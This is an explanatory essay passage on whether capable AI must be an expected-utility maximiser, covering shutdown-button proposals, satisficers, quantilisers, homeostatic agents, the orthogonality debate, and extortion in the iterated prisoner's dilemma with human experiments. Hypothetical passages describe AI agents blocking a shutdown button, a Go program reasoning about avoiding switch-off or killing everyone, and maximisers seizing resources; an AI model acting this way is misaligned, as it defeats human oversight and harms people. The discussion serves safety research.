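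The article was meant to support the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. A commenter objected that once the agent has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button, it will behave like an agent with complete preferences and stop people from pressing it. The agent could equally well have picked another plan, but that doesn't help someone who is trying to press the button.

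Incomplete preferences don't stop an agent from being destructive. If it can't compare paperclips with a forest, it may keep the forest or flatten it, and either choice is consistent with its preferences. A capable agent can have incomplete preferences, so it needn't be an expected-utility maximiser, but a designer who wants the forest to survive has to add something else.

### Would an AI repair itself?

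Some successful decision-makers have circular preferences and do nothing about them. Suppose a company's three directors vote on where to open an office. One ranks Leeds first, then York, then Hull; another ranks them York, Hull, Leeds; and the third ranks them Hull, Leeds, York. Majorities prefer Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds. Somebody could in principle pump money out of this board, but they would have to know how the directors will vote, control all three sites and get the board to keep paying. Companies usually lose money in other ways, such as to suppliers who lie to them or competitors who know more, and consistent preferences would not prevent those losses.

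Checking preferences for consistency also takes time. An agent with only 100 options has 161,700 sets of three to check for circular preferences, and it might do better to spend that time learning about the world. None of this affects Gustafsson's argument, because he holds that circular preferences are irrational even if no exploiter turns up. But a forecast about AI depends on how often exploiters turn up and how much they take.

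An agent's attempt to repair its inconsistent preferences can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet now values pears and bananas equally. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but she doesn't think anyone knows where a long series of repairs by a confused agent would lead.

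Some machines might never start to make themselves more consistent. Grace describes a robot that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It has no tendency to become more consistent unless one of those rules leads it to examine its own design. She argues that buyers may prefer such machines. If a maximiser does great damage whenever its goal differs slightly from what its owner wanted, owners have a reason to buy something less single-minded, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace acknowledges that this incentive is weaker when the damage falls on other people.

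### Maximising what?

Even if an AI does become an expected-utility maximiser, not much follows until we know what its utility depends on. If you can choose the utility function after watching the behaviour, you can describe any behaviour as maximising something. The economist Amartya Sen made this point about people in 1977, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah later made it about machines. For example, the academic in the dean's office may like to hold the assistant contract at two o'clock, the associate contract at three and the full professorship at four, in which case she has paid $60 for three things she wanted. You could also give a score of 1 to whatever an agent actually does and 0 to everything else, and then even a stone lying still would count as a perfect maximiser.

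Gustafsson blocks redescriptions like these by limiting which differences a rational agent may care about. That is a reasonable view, but people who use the money pump to argue that AI is dangerous can't easily adopt it, because they usually accept the orthogonality thesis as well. If one agent can want nothing but paperclips, it is hard to see why another couldn't want a particular contract at three o'clock.

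A modest version of the coherence argument still holds. An agent that trades often, and notices that it is losing something through its circular preferences, has a reason to make them consistent. Where this happens, it will probably come to look more like an expected-utility maximiser. But it can still have a level that counts as enough. Suppose an agent gives a score of 1 to every future in which a certain lake stays at its present level and 0 to every other future. It meets all four conditions, and extra water, land or money helps only by making that level more secure. The dangerous cases need a further assumption, either that the score keeps rising with resources or that more resources can always make the goal more secure.

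### Stopping at good enough

If rationality doesn't force an agent to want more and more, a designer can build something other than a maximiser. The oldest alternative is the *satisficer*, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. For example, someone who needs two bedrooms for under £1,000 a month rents the first flat that qualifies and ignores the other advertisements. A satisficer that wanted 32 paperclips might settle for a 99 per cent chance of having them, and so stop after counting them once.

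The standard rules out only plans that are too poor. Building a maximiser to make the paperclips would also meet it, probably by a wide margin, so the satisficer has no reason to prefer either that plan or making the paperclips itself. It chooses whichever it considers first, and the standard doesn't determine which that is. Telling the agent to save effort could make things worse, since handing the job to a powerful helper may be the easiest plan that qualifies.

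### Sampling from ordinary actions

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, a design that controls which acceptable plan the agent chooses. The designer starts with the actions that people doing the job might take and estimates how often they take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up 1 per cent of what people do. It then picks one of those at random, with each action's probability proportional to how often people take it.

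Suppose that one in every million ordinary actions is disastrous. In the worst case, the disastrous actions score so well that they all fall within the best 1 per cent. The chance that the agent picks one is then

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If they score too badly to make the cut, the chance is zero. In general, if the agent keeps the best fraction *q*, it takes an action that people take with probability *p* no more than *p*/*q* of the time. A maximiser would take the disastrous action every time if it had the highest score. When *q* is 1 the agent simply imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions on the list.

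The risk of one in 10,000 is for a single choice. If the agent makes 10,000 independent choices at that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. A designer can reduce the problem by having the agent choose a plan for a whole week at once, so that the limit applies to the week. But then the designer has to estimate how often people's weekly plans end in disaster, which is harder.

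The limit also offers no protection against harm that people do routinely. Suppose five farmers in every hundred pump their wells faster than rain refills them, and these five make the most money. If the agent's score is the farm's income, the highest-scoring 1 per cent of farming consists entirely of overpumping, so a quantiliser that chooses from that 1 per cent would overpump every time. The formula limits the probability of overpumping to 0.05/0.01, which is 5, and this rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilisers are designed to avoid strange and rare disasters, but much extraction is ordinary and common.

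The design also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one person in a billion would think of a brilliant and harmless plan, the quantiliser will choose it at most once in ten million attempts. A developer who wants results beyond the best human work therefore has a reason to lower *q*, which raises the risk of disaster.

### Keeping quantities near a set level

A *homeostatic agent* keeps several quantities near set levels, so that too much is as bad as too little. For one quantity *x* with a set level *s*, its utility can be written as

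*U* = −(*x* − *s*)²

If the quantity is the temperature of a room and the set level is 20 degrees, the agent scores 0 at 20 degrees, −4 at 18 or 22, and −100 at 30. With several quantities, it adds up the scores. Squaring the errors makes large ones count for much more than small ones, so the agent usually works first on whichever quantity is furthest from its set level.

Animals seem to work partly in this way. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces don't pursue reproduction as their one aim. They have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even for salt, several systems, including taste receptors and detectors in the blood, keep an animal's intake near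 a healthy level. The paper was a response to one by David Silver and others, which proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence.

Their complaint about single rewards can be put mathematically. Suppose an animal can find 10 units of food and no water, 10 of water and no food, or 4 of each. We could give food and water fixed weights that add up to 1 and have the animal maximise the weighted sum. The balanced option then scores 4 whatever the weights are. But at least one weight must be a half or more, so one of the lopsided options scores at least 5, and no choice of weights will make the animal pick the balanced option. A homeostatic agent would pick it. If the agent has a set level of 5 for each resource and loses points equal to the square of each deviation, the lopsided options score −50 and the balanced one scores −2.

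The homeostatic formula still produces a single number, and the agent still picks the option where that number is highest. Vamplew and colleagues would prefer to keep the objectives separate, partly so that an agent can adapt quickly when their relative importance changes. The homeostatic agent differs from a food maximiser because its score has an upper limit, reached when every quantity is at its target level.

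Even so, an agent with a modest target can want enormous resources to make sure of hitting it. Grace imagines improving a thermostat until it seizes every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which might include upgrading the house, paying for research and building a vast mining empire. The formula shows why. If the agent is uncertain what the temperature will be, its expected utility is

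−(average temperature − *s*)² − variance

where the variance measures how widely the temperature might stray from its average. Suppose the average is already exactly right and the typical error is 1 degree, so the variance is 1. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of a degree raises the expected utility from −1 to −0.01. Reducing it to a hundredth raises it from −0.01 to −0.0001. The second improvement is worth only a hundredth as much as the first, but it is still worth something. If resources cost the agent nothing, it will go on acquiring them.

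A designer can respond by adding resources to the list of things the agent keeps near a set level. Suppose the agent is meant to control ten machines. With 1,000 it would be 990 over, and its score would fall by 990², or 980,100, while the improvement in temperature would add less than a hundredth of a point. But this penalty depends on how "control" is defined. If the machines belong to a company that does whatever the agent asks, the agent may still count only ten as its own. This is the same loophole the satisficer has, since in both cases the agent stays within its limits while something else acquires the resources. A short time horizon may be a simpler restraint. An agent that cares only about today's temperature has no use for a mine that will take ten years to dig.

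### Would a clever agent question its goal?

All these designs rely on someone building in the restraint, but some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent might restrain itself. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean *general intelligence*, the broad ability that people have, but more of it. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental intelligence*, an agent's skill at reaching a goal it has been given. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, each in its own sense, but deny that together they show that AI threatens human survival.

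Müller and Cannon imagine a program that is superhumanly good at winning at Go. According to the usual story, it could work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. A real game-playing program considers none of this, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the wider situation. People who can do that also ask whether the game is worth winning, as when an adult lets a child win. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the program would reason widely enough to think of robbing a bank but not widely enough to question its goal. They accept that a narrower, purely instrumental AI could cause great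 damage if people designed or used it badly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could think about its final goal, and sometimes would. But it would judge any new goal by its present one, as in the example of Gandhi and the pill, so a paperclip maximiser would usually refuse to switch to protecting ecosystems. In the exception he gives, a more powerful AI offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser switches, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if not. The maximiser then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

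Häggström also distinguishes between considering a thought and concluding that it is true, since Müller and Cannon might mean either when they say that a thought is not "accessible" to the program. The program can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it may not conclude that it would be. Similarly, a more intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone would not reduce the program's wins, then the program would be right to conclude that killing everyone is not bad.

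Häggström acknowledges that the reply fails if three controversial claims in moral philosophy are all true: that some things are objectively right or wrong, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which, and that finding out would compel it to act accordingly. He doubts that all three are true. Even if they were, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure.

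Häggström's argument works best for an agent that already has one settled final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an agent capable of this had never really had the goal of maximising paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also doubts whether humans have final goals at all, and suggests that we are ready to change direction because we are confused about what we want. Agents with preferential gaps, or machines like Grace's tidying robot, may be in the same position. They have no single standard for judging a proposed change to their goals, so reflection could alter what they want, though it might make them greedier as easily as kinder. Müller and Cannon's challenge is therefore more serious for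 agents that are not yet maximisers than for those that are.

Following a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one point if an objective morality compels every intelligent agent. The true number of possible endpoints could also lie in between. Häggström's test also applies to the restrained designs. A homeostatic agent would usually reject a change that made it want more, because the change wouldn't keep its quantities nearer their set levels. A satisficer would often accept becoming a maximiser, because it requires only that the change be good enough.

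## When can one player extort another in a repeated game?

How much an agent can take from others depends on how they respond. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma nobody can respond, because the game ends once both players have moved. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves.

Repetition makes no difference to rational players who know which round is the last. Both will defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, cooperation becomes possible when the players don't know how long the game will last.

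Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *δ*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − *δ*) points. A player who defects now gets 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *δ* is a half or more.

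The same threat can hold an unfair arrangement together. Suppose one player always cooperates, and the other cooperates and defects in alternate rounds. The first player averages 1.5 points per round and the second averages 4, but 1.5 is still more than the 1 point per round the first player would get if the arrangement broke down. If the chance of another round is at least about 85 per cent, neither player gains by breaking it. Mutual defection for ever is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

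Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the game is likely enough to continue, any pair of average scores that the players can reach and that gives each more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. Two perfectly rational players could therefore settle on a fair split, a very unfair one or no cooperation at all, and the theorem doesn't predict which.

### Tit for tat

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments to find out which strategies did well in practice. The winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod identified four properties of successful strategies: they never defect first, they retaliate, they forgive, and they are easy for opponents to understand.

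The mathematician Mike Shulman points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) that tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It wins tournaments by getting 3 points a round with everyone willing to cooperate.

Tit for tat can also spread among players who always defect. In a match of ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each and two defectors get 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 14 and the tit-for-tat player gets 9. If everyone plays everyone, tit for tat scores higher on average once more than 1 in 17 players use it.

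One mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a series of retaliations, so versions that sometimes forgive do better when players make mistakes. Later tournaments have also shown that a strategy's success depends heavily on the other entrants. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the different types of tournament.

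### How to fix the split

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can impose an unequal split without any agreement. Press found the first such strategies by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), an online exchange about the paper, he recalls that his search program kept crashing because it assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false for some strategies of the opponent.

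Suppose Ann wants three times Bob's *surplus*, which is the amount by which a player's average score exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection. She looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that Ann cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated (CC) | 11/13 |
| Ann cooperated, Bob defected (CD) | 1/2 |
| Ann defected, Bob cooperated (DC) | 7/26 |
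| Both defected (DD) | 0 |

To see why this works, count how often Ann changes her move. She can't switch from cooperating to defecting twice without switching back in between, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally common. Let CC, CD, DC and DD stand for the share of rounds with each outcome. Ann switches to defection after 2/13 of the CC rounds and half of the CD rounds, and she switches to cooperation after 7/26 of the DC rounds. So

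(2/13)CC + (1/2)CD = (7/26)DC

and multiplying by 26 gives

4CC + 13CD = 7DC.

Now compare the surpluses. Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives

Ann's surplus = 2CC − CD + 4DC

Bob's surplus = 2CC + 4CD − DC

Ann's surplus minus three times Bob's is −4CC − 13CD + 7DC. The switching equation makes this zero, so Ann's surplus is three times Bob's whatever Bob does.

The argument follows an elementary proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson had used determinants, a tool from matrix algebra, and called these strategies *zero-determinant* because Ann's choice of probabilities makes one determinant zero. Ann can enforce other ratios in the same way. For each outcome, she subtracts the chosen multiple of Bob's surplus from her own, then divides the four results by a number large enough that they can serve as changes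 in probability. For a multiple of three, the results are −4, −13, 7 and 0, and dividing by 26 gives the strategy in the table.

Bob can still choose how large both surpluses are, and he does best by always cooperating. Then only CC and DC occur, in a ratio of seven to four. Ann averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Bob averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If Ann demands more, Bob's best score falls:

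| Ann's multiple of Bob's surplus | Ann's score | Bob's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Limit as the multiple grows | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

Ann's gain is smaller than Bob's loss in every row. She also has to leave Bob some gain, because at the limit he gains nothing by cooperating.

Press and Dyson expected Bob to give in if he improved his own score step by step without considering Ann's motives. They simulated such a player against an extortioner who demanded a surplus five times his. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, though they didn't prove that he always would.

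The type of strategy that allows extortion can also enforce a fair agreement. Another strategy of this type lets Ann fix Bob's score at any value between 1 and 3, although she can't fix her own. Press suggested that two players who both know this could make an enforceable treaty, in which each sets the other's score to 3. Cheating wouldn't raise the cheat's score, and the other player could lower it as a penalty.

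### Refusing, and refusing to bend

Bob can reject Ann's terms by always defecting. He then loses 0.91 points a round and Ann loses 2.73, so if she is watching her score she may offer him a better deal. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if Ann has fixed her strategy and no longer responds to her score. In laboratory tests some people do punish extortioners, though *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports a result in the extortioner's favour.

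If Bob demands three times Ann's surplus while she demands three times his, each surplus must equal nine times itself, so both are zero. The players get 1 point each, because neither ever cooperates again after a round in which both defect. An extortioner also gets 1 point against tit for tat, which forces equal scores.

Bob has a better reply if Ann is the one who adapts. Suppose he always cooperates unless Ann defected in the previous round. If she did, he cooperates with probability 1/13 if he cooperated in that round, and 2/13 if he defected too. Applying the switching argument to Bob shows that his score falls short of 3 by one and a half times as much as Ann's does. This is a *generous* strategy, because Bob bears the larger share of any loss.

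Ann now gets about 1.86 points if she demands three times Bob's surplus, 2 if she demands twice his surplus, and 3 if she asks for an equal share. If she wants the highest score, she will stop extorting him. Researchers call strategies that hold out for fairness in this way *unbending*. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) applies the idea to populations in which players interact with their neighbours. In these contests, a player who can stick to a strategy while the other adjusts has the advantage, whether fair or greedy.

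### Winning matches and losing the population

Press and Dyson's title refers to an "evolutionary opponent", but they meant one player who learns. In an exchange with them, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that evolution needs a population. As a successful strategy spreads through a population, its users meet one another more often, and two extortioners get nothing from each other.

The table compares Ann's three-to-one extortion with Bob's generous strategy and with *Pavlov*, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Each figure is the row strategy's average score against the column strategy.

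| | Extortioner | Pavlov | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.00 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| **Pavlov** | 1.45 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **Generous** | 1.29 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The extortioner outscores both rivals head to head. But its score is the lowest in every column, so its share of a large population shrinks whatever the mix of strategies.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) reports the same pattern for a strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2. The strategy gets about 2.45 against Pavlov, so it wins every match, but two score-fixers get only 2 from each other, while two Pavlov players get 3. In simulations with 1,024 players, Pavlov drove the score-fixing strategy to extinction. When Adami and Hintze let the strategies mutate, the score-fixing strategy evolved into a cooperative one that it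 would have beaten without mutation.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that in any population of more than two, selection favours replacing an extortionate strategy with a suitable generous one. In simulations that drew new strategies from all those that remember one round, larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as chance would predict. Those strategies weren't too generous, in that a player using one in a large population loses less than twice as much as the opponent when cooperation breaks down.

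Dyson concluded from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin that "cooperation loses and defection wins". An extortionate strategy had come second from last on points but second in matches won, while a generous one scored well but won few matches. Dyson thought evolution would favour strategies that win matches. It usually favours strategies with high total scores, but he is right about contests where only relative success counts, such as two rivals competing for one job.

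Small populations come close to that. Suppose a lone Pavlov player lives among three-to-one extortioners. In each match, the Pavlov player gets a third of the extortioner's surplus. But each extortioner gets that surplus only against Pavlov and nothing against other extortioners, so with *M* players it averages 1/(*M* − 1) of that surplus per match. With three players the extortioners are ahead, with four they tie, and with five or more they fall behind. Hilbe and colleagues found in broader simulations that extortion lost its advantage once the population exceeded about ten.

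They also found that extortioners can help cooperation start. Among players who always defect, an extortioner does exactly as well as everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. Pavlov, which would have struggled against the defectors, can then take over from the extortioners.

### Extortioners who never meet

Extortioners do badly against each other, but they avoid this problem if they belong to a different population from their victims. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts (smaller organisms living in or on the host). When both sides evolved at the same speed, all of them ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they evolved to cooperate, and the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

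The hosts benefited from evolving slowly. An extortioner that evolved quickly would start defecting every time once its partners cooperated. The partners would then stop cooperating, and both sides would end up with nothing. Biologists call an advantage of slow evolution the Red King effect.

Extortioners can also protect themselves by recognising one another. Adami and Hintze tagged their score-fixing players so that they cooperated among themselves and used the strategy only on outsiders. Against players who always defect, this group takes over if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population. But if the outsiders can recognise one another too, the group needs more than 69 per cent. Outsiders can copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived.

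### Sebastian's conditions

The research supports some of Sebastian's five conditions for extortion better than others.

Extortion is also possible with more than two players. Christian Hilbe and others extended the theory to larger groups in 2014, and Ann's switches still balance however many people are playing. But a group can limit what she takes. Suppose 11 people each decide whether to put £1 into a pot, and someone triples the pot and shares it equally among all 11. If everyone but Ann pays, she makes £2.73 and each of the others makes £1.73 after subtracting their £1, so she makes about 1.58 times as much as they do. She can't guarantee herself a higher ratio. Her strategy also ties her score only to the average of the other ten, so each of them would rather someone else paid.

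Extortion does not require the victim to have a limited memory. Press and Dyson proved in an appendix that Bob gains nothing by remembering more than Ann does. From her side, his use of older rounds is just another way of generating random moves. The switching argument leads to the same conclusion because it doesn't depend on how Bob chooses. Even if he remembered the whole game, his surplus could still be a third of hers.

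Memory does matter in a population, because a player with a long memory can recognise copies of itself by their moves and treat them differently. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) compared 164 strategies in simulated populations and found that long memories often helped. Some of the strategies they trained evolved a "handshake", an opening series of moves that identified others using the same strategy and helped to keep invaders out. Long memories don't make extortion succeed, though, because Stewart and Plotkin proved that generous strategies resist replacement by invaders with any length of memory.

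The condition of *one-sided adaptation* holds up best. Ann gets her 3.73 points only if Bob adjusts to her and she doesn't adjust to him. This condition also covers most of what Sebastian says about players acting on different timescales, since the slow hosts won by hardly adapting while the symbionts adapted. Bob must also care only about his own score, which Sebastian doesn't list as a separate condition. If Bob dislikes unfairness enough to give up 0.91 points a round, he will refuse, and Ann will get 1.

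Being able to leave protects Bob only if his alternative is worth more than the 1 point a round he can guarantee himself by always defecting. If the alternative is worth 2, he will leave when Ann demands a surplus more than 8/3 times his. If it is worth 2.5, her limit is about 1.56 times. Extortion disappears only when the alternative is as good as mutual cooperation.

Exit can also help cooperation in larger groups. Sebastian claims, citing a 2002 paper by Christoph Hauert and others, that cooperation in large groups collapses unless people can choose whether to take part. The pot of money illustrates one possible reason. With 11 players, a person gets back only 27p for each pound they pay in. If enough people give up and leave that only two remain, each gets back £1.50 per pound, so paying is worthwhile even for someone selfish. These gains may then attract more people, and players are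 again tempted to pay nothing.

*Unequal power.* Ann and Bob have the same moves and the same payoffs, so Ann's strategy doesn't require her to have more power. Power could still help her by removing Bob's alternatives or by letting her hold out if he refuses to give in for a long time. Sebastian's conditions therefore make extortion easier or more profitable, but only the difference in willingness to adapt is essential to Press and Dyson's result.

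### No strategy is safe for ever

Generous players and Pavlov players do well in these populations, but their success may not last. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no *pure* strategy (one that never chooses at random) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated dilemma. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection removes any rare alternative.

Tit for tat shows how this kind of stability fails. Suppose everyone uses it and a few people start cooperating unconditionally. Nobody defects, so the two types get the same score, and the unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. In a ten-round match, someone who always defects gets 14 points against tit for tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while any two of the other players get 30 each. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, a rare defector does better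 than everyone else. Defectors can then take over, until enough tit-for-tat players appear by chance to restart cooperation.

Strategies that choose moves partly at random face a similar problem. Stewart and Plotkin later noted that there is "rarely if ever" a single evolutionarily stable strategy, because many different strategies behave alike when they meet and can replace one another by chance. They therefore looked for *robust* strategies, which others can replace by chance but not because selection favours them. This weaker standard allows an attractor to consist of many similar strategies. A population could stay cooperative for a very long time while its members changed from one cooperative strategy to another.

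Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that evolution could end in either cooperation or defection, depending on how often strategies mutated, how quickly players were replaced and how much they remembered. Neither outcome occurred from every starting point and under all conditions.

All these results also assume fixed payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let the payoffs evolve too. Cooperating costs a player *C* and gives the partner *B*, and in their main simulation *B* rises by 1.25 for every 1 that *C* rises. The game starts with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player. At a cost of 9 the benefit is 13, and mutual cooperation is worth 4. Cooperators do better as the stakes rise, so selection favours higher stakes at first. But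 a player who defects on a cooperator gets the whole benefit without bearing the cost, and *B*/*C* has fallen from 3 to about 1.4. Fewer cooperative strategies can resist defectors at that ratio, and cooperation collapses. The population can end up with a lower average payoff even though mutual cooperation would now be worth more than at the start.

The outcome depends on how the payoffs change. If benefits grow while costs stay the same, cooperation survives. If exploited players can recover part of what they lose, the game eventually stops being a prisoner's dilemma, and most players end up taking turns cooperating and defecting.

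## Do people give in to extortion, and do more intelligent players cooperate more?

Press and Dyson expected that a player who only wants points would give in to an extortioner. People may also want fair treatment or revenge, so researchers have paid students to play against extortionate programs and against one another. The German experiments below use the usual payoffs at ten cents a point, so mutual cooperation earns each player 30 cents a round.

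### Sixty rounds against a hidden program

For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students knew there would be many rounds but not how many, and nobody told them whether the opponent was a person or a machine.

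Two of the programs were extortionate. The strong one kept its surplus at three times the student's, as Ann did, and the mild one kept its surplus at one and a half times the student's. The other two were generous. When scores fell below the 30 cents for mutual cooperation, the strong generous program fell short by three times as much as the student, and the mild one by one and a half times as much. Against all four programs, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating. The table gives average earnings per round in cents.

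| Program | Students | Program's earnings | Student's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 | 28.0 |

The extortionate programs out-earned the students they played, but they earned less than the generous programs did. The strong extortioner would have made about 37 cents a round if its opponents had always cooperated. But students cooperated with the extortionate programs in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

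For every ten percentage points less that a student cooperated with the strong extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues see this refusal to cooperate as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. In the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* (2014), Milinski recalls that many of them "developed real feelings of hatred towards their unknown opponent".

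Tit for tat, which requires no view about fairness, could explain part of the result. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program cooperated, and 22 per cent of the time after it defected, which resembles tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate throughout with a generous program, which opens by cooperating and continues as long as its partner does. The extortioners open by defecting and never cooperate after a round in which both players defected, so a tit-for-tat player would soon be stuck in mutual defection with them.

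### The figure of 418 per cent

Sebastian says that generous strategies earned 418 per cent more than extortionate ones in this experiment. The published figure is "more than 18 per cent", which matches the table. Weighted by the number of students, the extortionate programs averaged 19.9 cents a round and the generous ones 23.6, about 18 per cent more. If the advantage were 418 per cent, the generous programs would have averaged about 103 cents a round, but the most anyone can earn in a round is 50.

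The extra digit probably appeared when software extracted the text from the PDF of the article by Hilbe and colleagues. The extraction turns the "greater than" sign into a 4, so ">18%" becomes "418%" and, a few lines later, ">63%" becomes "463%". Sebastian evidently missed this error when he checked his citations. The correct figure still favours generosity, but by less than a fifth, and a later experiment reversed the result.

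### Five hundred rounds against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students in Germany had too little time to learn, and that the possibility of playing a person changed their behaviour. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University in China and used the strong extortionate and strong generous programs from the earlier experiment. Half of the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Within each half, the researchers told some students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and told the others only that they had a "fixed opponent". Each combination of program, number of rounds and instructions had 32 students.

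When students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a program, extortionate programs averaged 2.94 points a round, 30 per cent more than the 2.26 points for generous ones. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points a round that each player gets from mutual cooperation. Students facing an extortionate program cooperated in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. Under the three-to-one rule, they averaged about 1.65 points a round out of a possible 1.91.

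Neither change was enough by itself. With 60 rounds and a known program, the two strategies earned about the same. When students didn't know they were playing a program, generosity earned more in the short game, and its lead was even clearer in the long one. Nationality is also unlikely to explain the difference between the German and Chinese results, since the Chinese students behaved much like the German ones under similar conditions.

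Players need time to learn whether cooperating benefits them, because the programs choose some of their moves at random. A student who tries it for a few rounds may be unlucky and conclude that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine and so resent it less.

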